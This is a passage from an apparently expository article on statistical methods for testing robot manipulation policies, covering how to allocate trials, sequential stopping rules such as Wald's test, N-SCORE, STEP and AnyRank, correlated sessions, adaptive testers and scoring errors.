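| Kinds tested | Trials of each | Chance of finding a weakness with a 50% failure rate | Chance of finding a weakness with a 10% failure rate | 95% upper bound for one kind if none of its trials fail |
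|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 97% | 41% | 45% |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 33% | 26% |
| 2 | 25 | 20% | 19% | 11% |
| 1 | 50 | 10% | 10% | 5.8% |

Spreading the trials across slides is more likely to find the weakness, even when that weakness causes a failure in only one trial in ten. Repeating one slide 50 times will almost certainly reveal a weakness to that slide, but there is a 90% chance that the lab has picked the wrong slide. The drawback of spreading is that it leaves more uncertainty about each slide, as the last column shows. Five trials of a late slide to the left without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%, so they are very weak evidence that the arm can handle it.

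Fifty trials without a failure, spread across all ten kinds, support the 5.8% bound only for the average failure rate, as with the mixture of left and right slides.

With only five trials per kind of slide, the worst result is often due to luck. If the arm failed 12% of the time on all ten kinds, the chance that at least one kind would show two or more failures in five trials is about 70%. A lab that then reported a 40% failure rate for that kind would be giving more than triple the true rate. A fresh set of trials on the kind that looked worst would give a fairer estimate. One sensible way to use 100 trials is to run 50 across all ten kinds and the other 50 on the one or two that look worst.

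Spreading the trials also helps when comparing policies. If both policies face the same 50 slides, five of each kind, the paired test uses all 50 pairs to measure the average difference. Running all the trials on one slide wouldn't make that comparison much more precise, and the result would apply only to that slide.

A claim about slides in general, including kinds not on the list, requires testing more kinds of slide, not just more repetitions. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* shows this for unfamiliar objects, estimating that 20 objects with five trials each measure average success to within about 20 percentage points, while a 10-point margin takes about 93 objects.

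### Choosing the next experiment

A lab can also choose perturbations that take little work to set up. In *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies*, Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2024) make small changes to the scene or instruction of an ordinary test case, so the experimenter has less to rearrange. In their tests with a simulated block-pushing robot, moving the block to be pushed did little harm to the policy's performance, but reversing the direction in the instruction hurt it. When they changed "right" to "left", the policy kept pushing the block to the right. They made these changes before the rollout, not during it, but slides that share a starting scene save setup work in the same way.

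In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) let a statistical model choose the next experiment. They first run three trials of every policy on one random task. A small neural network then learns to predict how each policy will perform on each task, using task descriptions to share information between similar tasks.

The software makes ten slightly different versions of each prediction by randomly switching off parts of the network. Where the versions disagree most, a new trial should be most informative. This is the expected information gain, *I*, and the score for each possible experiment is

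score = *I* / (*λc* + 1)

where *c* is the cost of switching to that task and *λ* sets how much the cost matters. The lab runs the experiment with the highest score three times, retrains the network and repeats the process. One choice in ten is random, so that the network's early mistakes don't determine everything that follows.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on existing results instead of running new robot trials. The data included 81 tasks with five policies, 29 tasks with four, and 50 simulated tasks with ten. For the same cost, the method usually estimated average performance more accurately than random choice did, but it was hardly better at predicting the full range of outcomes.

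For an adversarial test, the list of tasks could become a list of perturbations. Switching from a left slide to a right slide takes almost no effort, so the lab would save little by avoiding such switches, but it would save more by avoiding changes that require different objects or a new layout. Anwar and colleagues treat the cost of a trial as fixed, although they note that a failure may leave spilled milk to clean up. A tester who provokes failures would have to clean up more often.

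The method is also meant to estimate performance everywhere, whereas an adversarial tester mostly wants to find where the policy is worst. Anwar and colleagues leave finding the worst cases to future work and say it would need a different way of choosing trials. Sharing information between similar descriptions could also hide a weakness. "Slide the mug left" and "slide the mug right" are nearly identical sentences, so after several successful slides to the right, the network might predict success on the left too. A lab using such a model should run a few trials of every perturbation on its list, whatever the model predicts.

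## Can testers stop early and keep the result valid?

A lab can also save trials by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. Detecting a drop in the mug arm's miss rate from 12% to 6% takes 356 trials per policy, or about 95 staff-hours, and few labs would want to run them all if the new policy were far ahead after 100. But a lab that repeats an ordinary significance test as results come in, and stops the first time it finds a significant difference, will report false differences much more often than it intends.

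### Repeated looks at an ordinary test

Suppose the lab compares its old and new mug policies, runs a significance test after each fifth of the trials, and stops the first time the result is significant at the 5% level. If the policies are equally good, each test has a 5% chance of showing a false difference. Five independent tests would have a 23% chance of showing at least one. The lab's chance is lower because each test includes all the earlier trials, but it is still 14%.

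Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published tables in 1969 showing how repeated looks at the data inflate the error rate. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives both the inflated rates and the stricter significance level for each look that brings the overall error rate back to 5%.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false difference, testing at 5% each time | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
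|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

These figures are for evenly spaced looks at normally distributed measurements, but Pocock reports that other kinds of outcome give broadly similar results.

A robot lab can easily test for significance after every trial. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) uses simulation to reproduce the part of the 1969 tables that covers testing whether a coin is fair after every toss. A fair coin failed the 5% test at least once in the first 50 tosses about 17% of the time, in the first 100 about 23%, and in the first 150 about 26%. A paired comparison of two equally good policies works the same way, because each scene in which only one of them succeeds is like a coin toss. If the lab kept testing long enough, it would be certain to find a "significant" difference between them.

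The simplest remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter significance level at each one. Pocock applies this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five planned looks. At the third look, the response rates were almost equal (45% and 47%). At the fifth, they were 34% and 53%. That difference would be significant in an ordinary test (*p* is about 0.04), but it did not meet the stricter level of 0.0158, so Pocock calls it interesting but inconclusive.

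Lan and DeMets (1983) removed the need to fix the number of looks in advance. Testers instead decide beforehand how quickly to use up their 5% error budget as the data come in. The threshold at each look then depends on the looks taken so far, not on how many will follow.

### Wald's test for one failure rate

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) went further, with a test that can be checked after every observation. Suppose the lab wants to know whether a new policy misses the rack in 10% of slides or 2%, and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. After each trial, it updates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far would be at a 2% miss rate than at a 10% miss rate. A success multiplies the ratio by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.089. A miss multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or one fifth. The lab accepts the 2% rate if the ratio reaches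 19 and the 10% rate if it falls to 1/19. Otherwise, it runs another trial.

The 19 comes from dividing 95% by 5%. Every sequence of results that leads the lab to accept a 2% miss rate is at least 19 times as probable when the true rate is 2% as when it is 10%. If the true rate is 10%, the lab therefore has at most a 1/19 chance, or about 5%, of accepting 2%.

If the policy never misses, the ratio reaches 19 after ln 19 / ln 1.089 = 34.6 trials, so the lab needs 35 straight successes. Each miss adds ln 5 / ln 1.089 = 18.9 to the number of successes required. The whole test fits in a small table that a tester could tape to the wall:

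| Misses so far | Accept 2% at trial | Accept 10% if the latest miss came by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | – |
| 1 | 55 | – |
| 2 | 75 | 5 |
| 3 | 95 | 25 |
| 4 | 115 | 45 |
| 5 | 135 | 64 |

The original mug arm had six misses in 50 trials. It would have failed this test by its fifth miss, unless all six misses came after trial 35.

Wald also found a simple way to estimate the test's average length. At a true miss rate of 2%, the logarithm of the ratio rises by an average of 0.98 × 0.0852 − 0.02 × 1.609 = 0.0513 per trial. If the test ends at ln 19 = 2.944 in 95% of cases and at −2.944 in the other 5%, the average end point is 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0513 gives an average of about 52 trials.

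That estimate is slightly too low because the ratio moves in jumps and usually passes the threshold instead of landing on it. Counting every possible sequence gives an average of about 55 trials when the true rate is 2% and about 38 when it is 10%. The error rates are 3% and 4.9%, respectively.

A fixed design with the same error limits needs 89 trials and accepts the lower miss rate if there are at most four misses. For a policy with a 2% miss rate, Wald's test therefore saves 34 trials on average, or about four and a half staff-hours at the pace of the mug test. About one in eight tests of such a policy would still run past 89 trials. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average at either of the two miss rates.

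If the true rate is about 5%, rather than 2% or 10%, the evidence favours neither side, the average length rises to about 75 trials, and the two verdicts are almost equally likely. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud, 2017) suggests that medical researchers rarely adopted Wald's test after its use in wartime quality control because a trial might never reach a decision. That seems less of a worry for the mug arm, because a robot lab can run another 20 trials much more easily than a hospital can recruit another 20 patients. The lab can also cap the number of trials if it accepts that some tests will end without a verdict.

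Accepting 2% means that the results fit a miss rate of 2% much better than one of 10%. It doesn't show that the true rate is 2%, and 35 trials without a miss still leave a 95% upper bound of 8.2%. The miss rate observed when a test stops is also a poor estimate. When the true rate is 2%, about half of all tests end after 35 trials with no misses, which gives an observed rate of 0%.

### Testing by betting

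Wald's test requires the lab to specify two failure rates in advance, but there is no obvious choice of rates when the question is whether policy B is better than policy A. N-SCORE, introduced in *Beyond Binary Success*, handles this by treating the comparison as a series of bets.

The lab starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that B will do better than A. Before each pair of trials it chooses a stake between 0 and 1. Afterwards it updates its wealth:

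new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × (score of B − score of A))

The scores lie between 0 and 1, so they can be successes and failures or the share of the task completed. If the wealth ever reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the permitted Type I error rate, the lab declares B better. For *α* = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

With a stake of one half, a pair in which only B succeeds multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a pair in which only A succeeds halves it. Ties leave it unchanged. Seven wins for B and none for A bring the wealth to 17.1, and an eighth brings it to 25.6, so eight are enough. If A wins one pair at the start, B needs ten wins.

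The method is valid because the bets don't make money on average unless B is better. If a lab ran the whole experiment many times with two equally good policies, its average wealth would stay at 1, whatever the stakes. If B were worse, the average would fall below 1. Neither average would rise above 1 if the lab stopped betting whenever its wealth reached 20. But if more than one experiment in 20 got that far, those experiments alone would push the average above 1, because wealth can't go below zero in the others. So when B is no better, at most 5% of experiments can ever reach 20, however long they run. Jean Ville published this result, known as Ville's inequality, in 1939.

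The argument covers every moment of the experiment at once, so the lab's reason for stopping doesn't matter. It can stop because the wealth reached 20, because time ran out, or because the gripper broke, as long as it counts every completed trial, including the one that broke the gripper. It can also continue past the planned end. In an earlier example, only the old mug policy missed in 12 scenes and only the new one missed in 4, which is not quite significant in a paired test. A lab that had planned an ordinary test of 50 scenes could not simply add more. A lab betting half-stakes could continue from a wealth of 8.1, and three more wins in a row for the new policy, ignoring ties, would take it past 20.

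The order of the results can matter. Suppose the new policy wins nine untied pairs and loses one. If the loss comes among the first eight pairs, the wealth ends at 19.2, just short of the target of 20. If the loss comes later, the wealth has already passed 20. The lab may keep that verdict after the loss, because Ville's inequality limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 if the new policy is no better.

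The best stake depends on how often B wins. If B wins 75% of the untied pairs, wealth grows fastest with a stake of one half and reaches 20 after roughly 23 untied pairs. If B wins only 60%, the best stake is 0.2 and the test takes roughly 150 untied pairs. A lab that kept staking half its wealth in that case would usually lose nearly all of it, even though B is better, because a win followed by a loss leaves only 75% of the wealth.

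N-SCORE therefore adjusts the stake during the test. It sorts the scores so far into groups, estimates how often each combination of scores will occur, and picks the stake with the fastest expected growth. A poor estimate slows the test but can't raise the false-positive rate, as long as the lab sets each stake before seeing the results it applies to. The guarantee also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same conditions, which may not hold if the tester adapts to the robot.

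### Confidence sequences

Betting can also produce an interval for a failure rate. The lab bets separately against every possible rate from 0% to 100%, with odds that would be fair if that rate were true. It rules out a rate when the bet against it reaches 20. The rates that remain form a confidence interval, and the series of intervals over the whole experiment is a confidence sequence. In at least 95% of experiments, every interval in the sequence contains the true rate.

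An ordinary 95% interval has its stated coverage only at a single sample size chosen in advance. An interval that keeps this coverage at every sample size has to be wider. The table compares the exact interval with a simple confidence sequence that weights all the alternative failure rates equally.

| Result | Exact interval for a fixed 50 trials | Confidence sequence at trial 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 12.9% |
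| 6 failures | 4.5% to 24.3% | 2.4% to 31.3% |

With this betting scheme, the lab would need 104 clean trials to get the upper limit down to 7.1%. Better bets would narrow the gap but could not close it at every sample size. A lab that knows it will run exactly 50 trials should use the exact interval, while one that wants to decide when to stop as results come in should use the confidence sequence.

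### STEP and a preset maximum

Betting tests stay valid for an unlimited number of trials, which few robot labs need. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* introduces STEP, a test for success-or-failure results that takes advantage of a fixed limit on the number of trials. The lab sets the maximum number of trials per policy and the maximum Type I error rate. Before the first trial, software checks every possible pair of success counts at every stage and marks those at which the lab may stop.

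The software spreads the error budget evenly over the experiment. With a 5% error rate and a maximum of 50 trials per policy, it releases another 0.1 percentage points after each pair of trials. At each stage, an optimization program marks as many stopping points as it can without exceeding the budget released so far. It checks this limit over a fine grid of success rates that two equally good policies might share. During the experiment, the lab only compares its current counts with the precomputed stopping points.

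The researchers applied STEP to real trials they had already recorded. In a towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 56% of its 50 trials and a later version in 92%. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each. In a second task, a two-armed robot stood a mug upright and wiped up a spill. Its policy succeeded 80% of the time with a familiar mug and towel but 28% with unfamiliar ones. STEP would have needed eight trials in each condition to detect the difference.

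In these tests, raising the maximum number of trials from 50 to 500 delayed stopping only slightly, from 19 trials to 23 for the towels and from 8 to 13 for the spill. This suggests that a lab should set a generous maximum, since doing so adds few trials if the policies perform very differently and lets the lab keep testing if they perform similarly.

STEP's often-quoted saving of up to 32% comes from a simulation and is relative to other sequential tests, not to a fixed sample size. Two versions of the Octo policy attempted three tasks, with 500 recorded trials per version on each task. To tell the versions apart, STEP needed 36 trials per version for putting a spoon on a towel, 131 for putting an eggplant in a basket, and 225 for stacking cubes, where the success rates were 0% and 3%. The total was 392 trials per version, compared with 554 and 578 for two earlier sequential methods. A hypothetical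 ideal test, given both success rates in advance, would have needed 289.

STEP used 74% fewer trials than running all 1,500 per version. The saving depends mostly on how many trials the lab would otherwise have run, so 74% shouldn't be taken as typical. For example, a lab that had planned 40 trials for the spoon task would have saved four.

### N-SCORE and progress scores

*Beyond Binary Success* tested N-SCORE on more than 4,500 recorded hardware rollouts and 2,000 simulated ones. Part of the data came from the Toyota Research Institute team's comparison of pretrained and single-task policies. There were five tasks in simulation, with 200 trials per policy, and five on hardware, with 50 per policy.

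| | All recorded trials | STEP on success or failure | N-SCORE on progress scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Hardware | 500 | 376 | 286 |

The headline saving of 70% comes from simulation. On hardware, where trials are expensive, the saving was 43%. Most of the trials run in simulation went to one task, turning an object upside down, which used all 400 of its trials without reaching a verdict. The other four tasks took 198 trials in total.

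Progress scores contributed much of the saving. An older betting method that used the same scores did about as well as N-SCORE, needing 604 trials in simulation and 260 on hardware. When N-SCORE used only successes and failures, it needed 1,488 trials in simulation, more than STEP. For the mug test, a progress score could therefore save more trials than a more sophisticated stopping rule. If the lab cares only about whether the mug reaches the rack, STEP is the better choice.

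N-SCORE's way of choosing stakes helped more with data from RoboArena, one of the shared test facilities described earlier. It needed 1,419 trials to separate all four policies in the comparison, while the older method could not separate two of them after 1,881.

### Ranking several policies

With more than two policies, the Bonferroni correction gives each pair a fixed share of the error budget. In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) run a betting test on every pair. When one pair is decided, they reassign its share to pairs that are still undecided, which then need less evidence.

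AnyRank also chooses which policy to run next. It picks at random, but favours policies that are delaying a comparison because they have had fewer trials than their rival. A policy drops out once its place in the ranking is settled, so the remaining trials go to the pairs that are hard to separate. If A beats B and B beats C, the lab can conclude that A beats C without testing that pair directly.

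Suppose a lab has three mug-handling policies, one of which drops nearly every mug. Bonferroni would keep a third of the error budget on each pair until the end. AnyRank would probably settle both comparisons with the bad policy within a few dozen trials, then use the whole error budget and all the remaining robot time to compare the other two.

On four RoboArena policies, AnyRank produced a full ranking with about half as many trials as Bonferroni, at a 10% risk of any error in the ranking. The savings were less consistent on artificial data with up to 5,000 trials per policy, where AnyRank needed 1,554 trials instead of 1,683 to rank five policies, and 3,259 instead of 5,191 to rank ten.

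The lab can also give AnyRank a prior guess about the ranking, for example from a simulator. The guess affects how AnyRank initially divides the budget, so a bad one can waste trials but can't make the ranking less reliable than promised. Even a good guess may save few trials. In a towel-folding comparison, a video model's predictions correlated strongly (0.89) with the real results but reduced the number of trials only from 204 to 195.

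AnyRank leaves policies tied when there isn't enough evidence to separate them. In a comparison of seven RoboArena policies, five remained tied for first place after 5,106 trials. Badithela and colleagues contrast this with the Bradley-Terry model, which RoboArena uses for its leaderboard. The model calculates a score for each policy from head-to-head preferences and always produces a complete ranking. Every version of the model they tried changed the order of some policies between 2,450 and 5,106 trials.

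### Keeping the running total from the tester

A sequential test can be statistically valid and still be biased by the people running it. Pocock warned that showing interim results to doctors could seriously affect their behavior for the rest of a trial, and recommended some secrecy. In an adversarial test, a tester who knows the running total could also slide the mug differently.

A colleague outside the room could enter the results and tell the tester only whether to continue. The lab should update the statistical test only after both policies have attempted the same scene. Otherwise the lab might stop after the new policy succeeds, without running the old policy on that scene.

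Whichever method the lab uses, it also has to make some choices before the first trial, including the score, the error rate, the rule for setting stakes and, for STEP, the maximum number of trials. Trying both N-SCORE and STEP on the same results and reporting whichever finished first would give the lab two chances of a false positive.

### Close contests and rare failures

Anytime validity also requires more trials when comparing policies. Under N-SCORE with half-stakes, B must win eight untied pairs in a row to be declared better. A lab that committed in advance to exactly five untied pairs could declare B better if it won all five, because two equally good policies would produce that result only 1 time in 32. On artificial success-or-failure data, N-SCORE needed an average of about 118 to 122 trials per policy to reach a decision, depending on the version, compared with 95 for STEP.

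Small differences are hard to detect under any stopping rule. The STEP researchers also ran a task in which a robot put a carrot on a plate. Octo succeeded in 68% of 100 trials and OpenVLA in 76% of another 100, but none of the sequential tests was conclusive. The policy with the higher success rate changed several times during testing. In simulations with a maximum of 100 trials per policy, every method had less than a 50% chance of detecting the hardest 10-point differences. A lab should therefore budget for the maximum number of trials rather than count on stopping early.

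Rare failures have a similar problem. To show that the mug arm hits the dummy hand in fewer than 1% of slides, the lab needs 299 trials without a strike. It can safely stop at the first strike, because the arm has already failed the test. *Average sample number*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives the average length of such a test as (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)/*p*, where *p* is the true strike rate and *n* the maximum number of trials. For *n* = 299, the average is 20 trials if the true strike rate is 5%, 95 if it is 1%, and 259 if it is 0.1%.

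Stopping early therefore saves a lot of work on dangerous arms but very little on safe ones, because a safe arm can pass only by completing all 299 trials. Wald's test also takes many trials to pass a safe arm. To accept a strike rate of 0.1% over a rate of 1%, with 5% error rates, it needs at least 326 trials, or about 43 staff-hours, and each strike adds about 254 more trials. A trial without a strike is only about 0.9% more likely at the lower rate than at the higher one, so each one adds very little evidence.

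## When do repeated trials stop being independent?

The bounds and sample sizes above assume that trials are independent draws from the same conditions, but real labs run trials in batches. For example, a tester runs ten slides on Monday afternoon with the same mug, half-open blinds and fingertips already used in 180 trials. If the low sun disrupts the policy, it affects all ten trials, so ten misses that day are closer to one independent observation than to ten.

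### What fifty trials are worth

Let ρ be the correlation between two trials from the same session. It is 0 if the session makes no difference and 1 if every trial in a session ends the same way. With *m* trials per session, the variance of the overall failure rate is larger than it would be for independent trials by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

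Each trial has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and its covariance with each of the *m* − 1 other trials in its session is ρ times that. These covariances multiply the variance of the estimated rate by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would carry the same information. For 50 trials in five sessions of ten, a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9, so the 50 trials carry as much information as about 26 independent ones.

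Even a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to large differences between days. The mug arm would show this correlation if it missed the rack in about 2% of slides on half the days and 22% on the other half, which still averages 12%.

| How the lab arranges 50 trials | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 | Worth, if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 session of 50 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 sessions of 25 | 15 | 6 |
| 5 sessions of 10 | 26 | 14 |
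| 10 sessions of 5 | 36 | 23 |
| 50 sessions of 1 | 50 | 50 |

Spreading the same trials over more days is therefore the cheapest remedy, although each extra session takes some setup time. A single long session is the worst choice, partly because the lab cannot measure how much sessions differ.

The confidence interval should also account for the grouping of trials into sessions. One simple method is to calculate a failure rate for each session and treat those rates as the data. Suppose five sessions of ten trials had 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4 misses. The average failure rate is still 12%, but the 95% interval, using the *t* distribution for five observations, runs from 0% to 32%, compared with 4.5% to 24% if all 50 trials were independent. These totals suggest a correlation of about 0.16 between trials in the same session, though five sessions are far too few to measure it well.

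Few robot studies report such a correlation. Arkhangelskiy reports one of 0.66 to 0.71 between the times of successive placements within an episode, which share a starting layout. With about 4.4 placements per episode, the formula gives a design effect of about 3.3 (the paper rounds it to 3.0), so an episode's placement times provide little more information than one independent time. A design effect of 2.25 better matched the observed power of his test on the curves, because whether a placement finishes within a given time limit is less strongly correlated than the time itself.

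A clean record needs more care because it contains no information about ρ. Suppose the arm can hit the dummy hand only on days when low sun blinds its camera, and on those days it almost always does within ten slides. Five clean sessions then count as five observations, one per day, and the 95% upper bound on the share of dangerous days is 45%. The 5.8% bound from 50 clean slides would describe the strike rate over those five afternoons but give very little information about the rest of the year.

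### Why new objects count for more than repeats

Objects and starting layouts create the same problem as sessions. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, work out how to divide trials between new scenes and repeats. If a lab tests *K* randomly chosen scenes with *J* attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

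(σ² + *B*/*J*) / *K*

where σ² is the variance of the true success rate from scene to scene and *B* is the average variance of a single attempt within a scene. (In their version, a scene can contain several tasks, which lowers *B*.) More repeats shrink only the second term. However many attempts the lab makes, the variance can't fall below σ²/*K*.

For the mug arm, suppose the miss rate averages 12% but varies from mug to mug with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Ten slides with each of five mugs give a standard error of 6.3 points. A hundred slides with each of the five, or 500 trials, reduce it to 4.7 points. One slide with each of 50 mugs gives 4.6 points, so those 50 trials estimate the miss rate for mugs in general about as precisely as the 500.

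Changing the object takes time, so one slide per mug isn't always the best plan. If changing to a new scene takes time *c*ₛ and each trial takes *c*ₜ, the most efficient number of trials per scene is √(*c*ₛ*B* / *c*ₜσ²). Using the figures above, if each trial takes four minutes and fetching a new mug adds one minute, the formula gives one or two slides per mug. If each new scene took an hour to build, it would give about 12.

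Gläßer and colleagues tested their approach on IKEA shelves, using a program to arrange the doors and drawers at random. Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, and Stretch, a wheeled robot, made 568 attempts to open them in labs in two countries. Spot opened 71% of the doors and Stretch 18%, a gap of 53 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 23 to 83 points when each scene counts as one observation. If all 192 door attempts had been independent, the interval would have been about 40 to 66 points, less than half as wide.

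With only a few scenes, the conclusion can change depending on which scenes happen to be chosen. Spot's success rate with doors was 67% in one subset of scenes and 100% in another. With drawers, Spot succeeded 88% of the time overall and Stretch 64%, but Spot scored 65% on one subset while Stretch scored 71% on another. Comparing those two subsets would have wrongly ranked Stretch above Spot.

Most published tests repeat a small number of scenes or objects. Of the 113 papers in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, 40 report tests on unfamiliar objects, and half of those used ten objects or fewer. *CLIFT* ran 100 rollouts per task, a large sample by the field's standards, but from only six starting layouts for packing boxes, ten for inserting a bottle and five for handing over a plate. Reusing the layouts makes comparisons between versions of the policy fairer, as the researchers intended, but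 they also trained each new version on rollouts from those layouts. The 96% success rate on the plate task therefore comes from five layouts the policy had already practised, and I would expect a lower rate on a new one.

Repeating trials with the same objects is the right choice when the claim is only about those objects. For example, a café that owns five mugs and will never buy another needs many trials with those five.

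### How large the shifts can be

The 22-point drop in Arkhangelskiy's tests, mentioned earlier, is one of the clearest measurements of a setup effect. When the external camera and the destination bin were on opposite sides of the workspace, the source bin blocked part of the camera's view of the destination, which hurt one policy much more than the others.

| Policy | Completion rate, same side | Completion rate, opposite sides | Drop (points) |
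|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 57.8% | 35.6% | 22.2 |
| OpenPI | 51.1% | 45.0% | 6.1 |
| ACT | 35.6% | 31.6% | 4.0 |
| SmolVLA | 12.1% | 9.5% | 2.6 |

GR00T led OpenPI by 7 points with one arrangement and trailed it by 9 with the other, so a lab that never moved its camera could have ranked either one higher. GR00T ran 69 episodes with the first arrangement and 59 with the second, and its drop between them is about 2.6 standard errors even if each episode counts as a single trial. The other three drops could be chance. The overall comparison remains fair because every policy had a nearly even mix of the two arrangements.

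Other shifts have been at least as large. The shirt-folding policy described earlier failed every trial after someone reorganized the lab, and AutoEval's success rate fell when its motors overheated. There is less evidence about slow wear. It hardly changed AutoEval's results over two months, but a worn fingertip could still matter a great deal when the robot is gripping a smooth ceramic mug.

Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *RoboChallenge* that they have seen a measured success rate go from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, with the same objects, task and policy. They control the starting scene closely but not changes in lighting or slow camera drift, arguing that a good policy should cope with these. In support, they altered the camera images from one typical run and found that the policies' outputs barely changed. This is thin evidence because it concerns backgrounds and blocked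 patches in a single input, while GR00T's trouble came from the camera's position.

A lab can't remove every shift, but it can stop shifts from favouring one policy by running both in every session, in random order within small blocks. If the old and new mug policies ran on different days instead, and the arm had the 2% and 22% days described above, there would be an even chance that the days alone would create a 20-point gap between the policies. The improvement the lab is looking for is only six points.

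Random order is useful with a single policy too. If the tester does all the left slides before lunch and all the right slides afterwards, errors caused by a warm motor will look like the policy's weakness on the right. Shuffling the slides prevents this, but it doesn't make trials from the same afternoon independent, so the lab still needs to test on several afternoons.

Repeated reference trials can reveal a shift while there is time to fix it. The lab keeps one old policy unchanged and runs it five times, without disturbance, at the start of every session. Suppose the policy normally succeeds 90% of the time, and the lab inspects the setup whenever it fails at least three of the five trials. Chance alone would trigger an inspection in fewer than 1% of sessions. If something had cut the success rate to 50%, the check would catch it half the time. The five trials take 20 minutes and detect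 only serious faults. Smaller shifts may show up only when the lab combines reference trials from many sessions.

### A tester who learns

The tester also changes during the experiment. Yakefu and colleagues compared three kinds of tester on two tasks. Experienced testers had collected the training data and tried to match it, novices had only read the instructions, and a third group had built the policies and wanted them to score well. The third group used the results of earlier runs to place objects in positions that looked random but where the robot tended to succeed, and they got higher success rates. The novices' results were the least stable because they sometimes happened to choose easy or hard positions.

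An adversarial tester does the same thing in the other direction. Suppose the tester's practice steadily raises the arm's chance of missing, from 4% on the first slide to 20% on the fiftieth. The lab would expect six misses, the same number as from an arm with a constant miss rate of 12%. But the lab has no single underlying rate to estimate, and 12% is probably too low for the fifty-first slide. The change would be hard to detect from the results, because the lab would expect two misses in the first 25 slides and four in the last 25, a split that a constant rate often produces.

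Betting methods can still bound the average of the 50 probabilities, each of which is the chance of failure on one trial given everything that happened before it, including what the tester has learned. The simplest case is the dummy hand, which had no strikes in 50 slides. To bet against an average strike rate *q*, the lab stakes all its imaginary money on every trial. A clean trial multiplies the money by 1/(1 − *q*), and a strike loses all of it. With *q* at 5.8%, 50 clean trials multiply the money by 20, enough to reject that average at the usual 5% error rate.

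The argument still holds if the tester changes between trials. Someone who knew the true strike probability *p*ₜ before each trial could bet on no strike at the fair payout of 1/(1 − *p*ₜ), and would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times their initial stake. If no strikes occur, the product of these payouts is at least as large as it would be if every trial had the average strike probability. The lab's calculation can therefore err only on the cautious side, and the 5.8% bound holds for the average strike probability.

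The all-or-nothing bet is useless once a failure occurs, so the lab needs a milder bet for misses of the rack. Against an average miss rate of 26%, it could multiply its money by 1.19 after each success and by 0.46 after each miss, which would leave it with 20 times its starting money after 44 successes and six misses. The upper limit on the average miss rate is then 26%, compared with 22% from the exact one-sided method for a constant rate. The 26% limit is the best case, because these payouts suit six misses and the lab would have had to guess them in advance.

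These bounds hold only if the lab fixes the ratio between the two payouts before the first trial and counts every trial. Raising the stakes partway through, as N-SCORE does, would give some trials more weight than others, so the result would no longer apply to the unweighted average. The bounds allow for learning and for good and bad days, but they cover only the tester and the days in the experiment, not what the same tester could do next week.

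A lab that wants a failure rate it can apply elsewhere has to stop the tester from adapting. Once any exploration is over, it can draw the direction, distance and timing of every counted slide from a sealed random list. Yakefu and colleagues had their testers match each starting scene to a saved image, and found the results more stable than those even experienced testers got on their own. Matching images doesn't control the slide itself, so the tester's skill will still have some effect. Using several testers and reporting each one's failure rate shows how much the result depends on the person, though three testers with 20 slides each still make a sample of only three people.

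The list also protects comparisons between policies. In an ordinary blind test, the tester prepares the scene before knowing which policy will run. An adversarial tester acts while the arm is moving, and Arkhangelskiy notes that policies have recognizable habits, such as how smoothly they move and how they grasp. A tester who has found one policy's weakness may recognize that policy within seconds and target the weakness. If the list has already fixed the slide, the tester has much less room to do this.

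### When the score is wrong

Scoring errors distort the failure rate even if the trials are independent. The Toyota audit found 2.31% disagreement about whether trials succeeded. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* also reports disagreement on 6.25% of the detailed questions about what the robot did, so those answers deserve somewhat less trust.

Errors of this size matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and the scorer catches every real failure but marks 2% of successes as failures. The measured rate is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 3%, and about two thirds of the recorded failures are actually successes.

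If *a* is the share of successes that the scorer marks as failures, and *b* is the share of failures that the scorer marks as successes, the lab can work backwards:

true failure rate = (measured rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

With a measured rate of 2.98%, *a* at 2% and *b* at zero, this gives 1%. But the lab has to know *a* and *b*, and an audit like Toyota's doesn't supply them, because a disagreement doesn't show which scorer was right and two people can make the same mistake. For some trials, the lab needs a more reliable verdict, for example from a force sensor in the dummy hand or a panel that watches the video in slow motion.

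Even then, *a* will be uncertain. If the panel checks 100 real successes and finds that the scorer marked two as failures, the 95% interval for *a* runs from 0.2% to 7%. A measured rate of 3% could then correspond to a true rate anywhere from zero to 2.8%. The formula gives a negative rate when the measured rate is below *a*. It works better for common failures, where it changes little, and would lower the mug arm's 12% to 10.2%.

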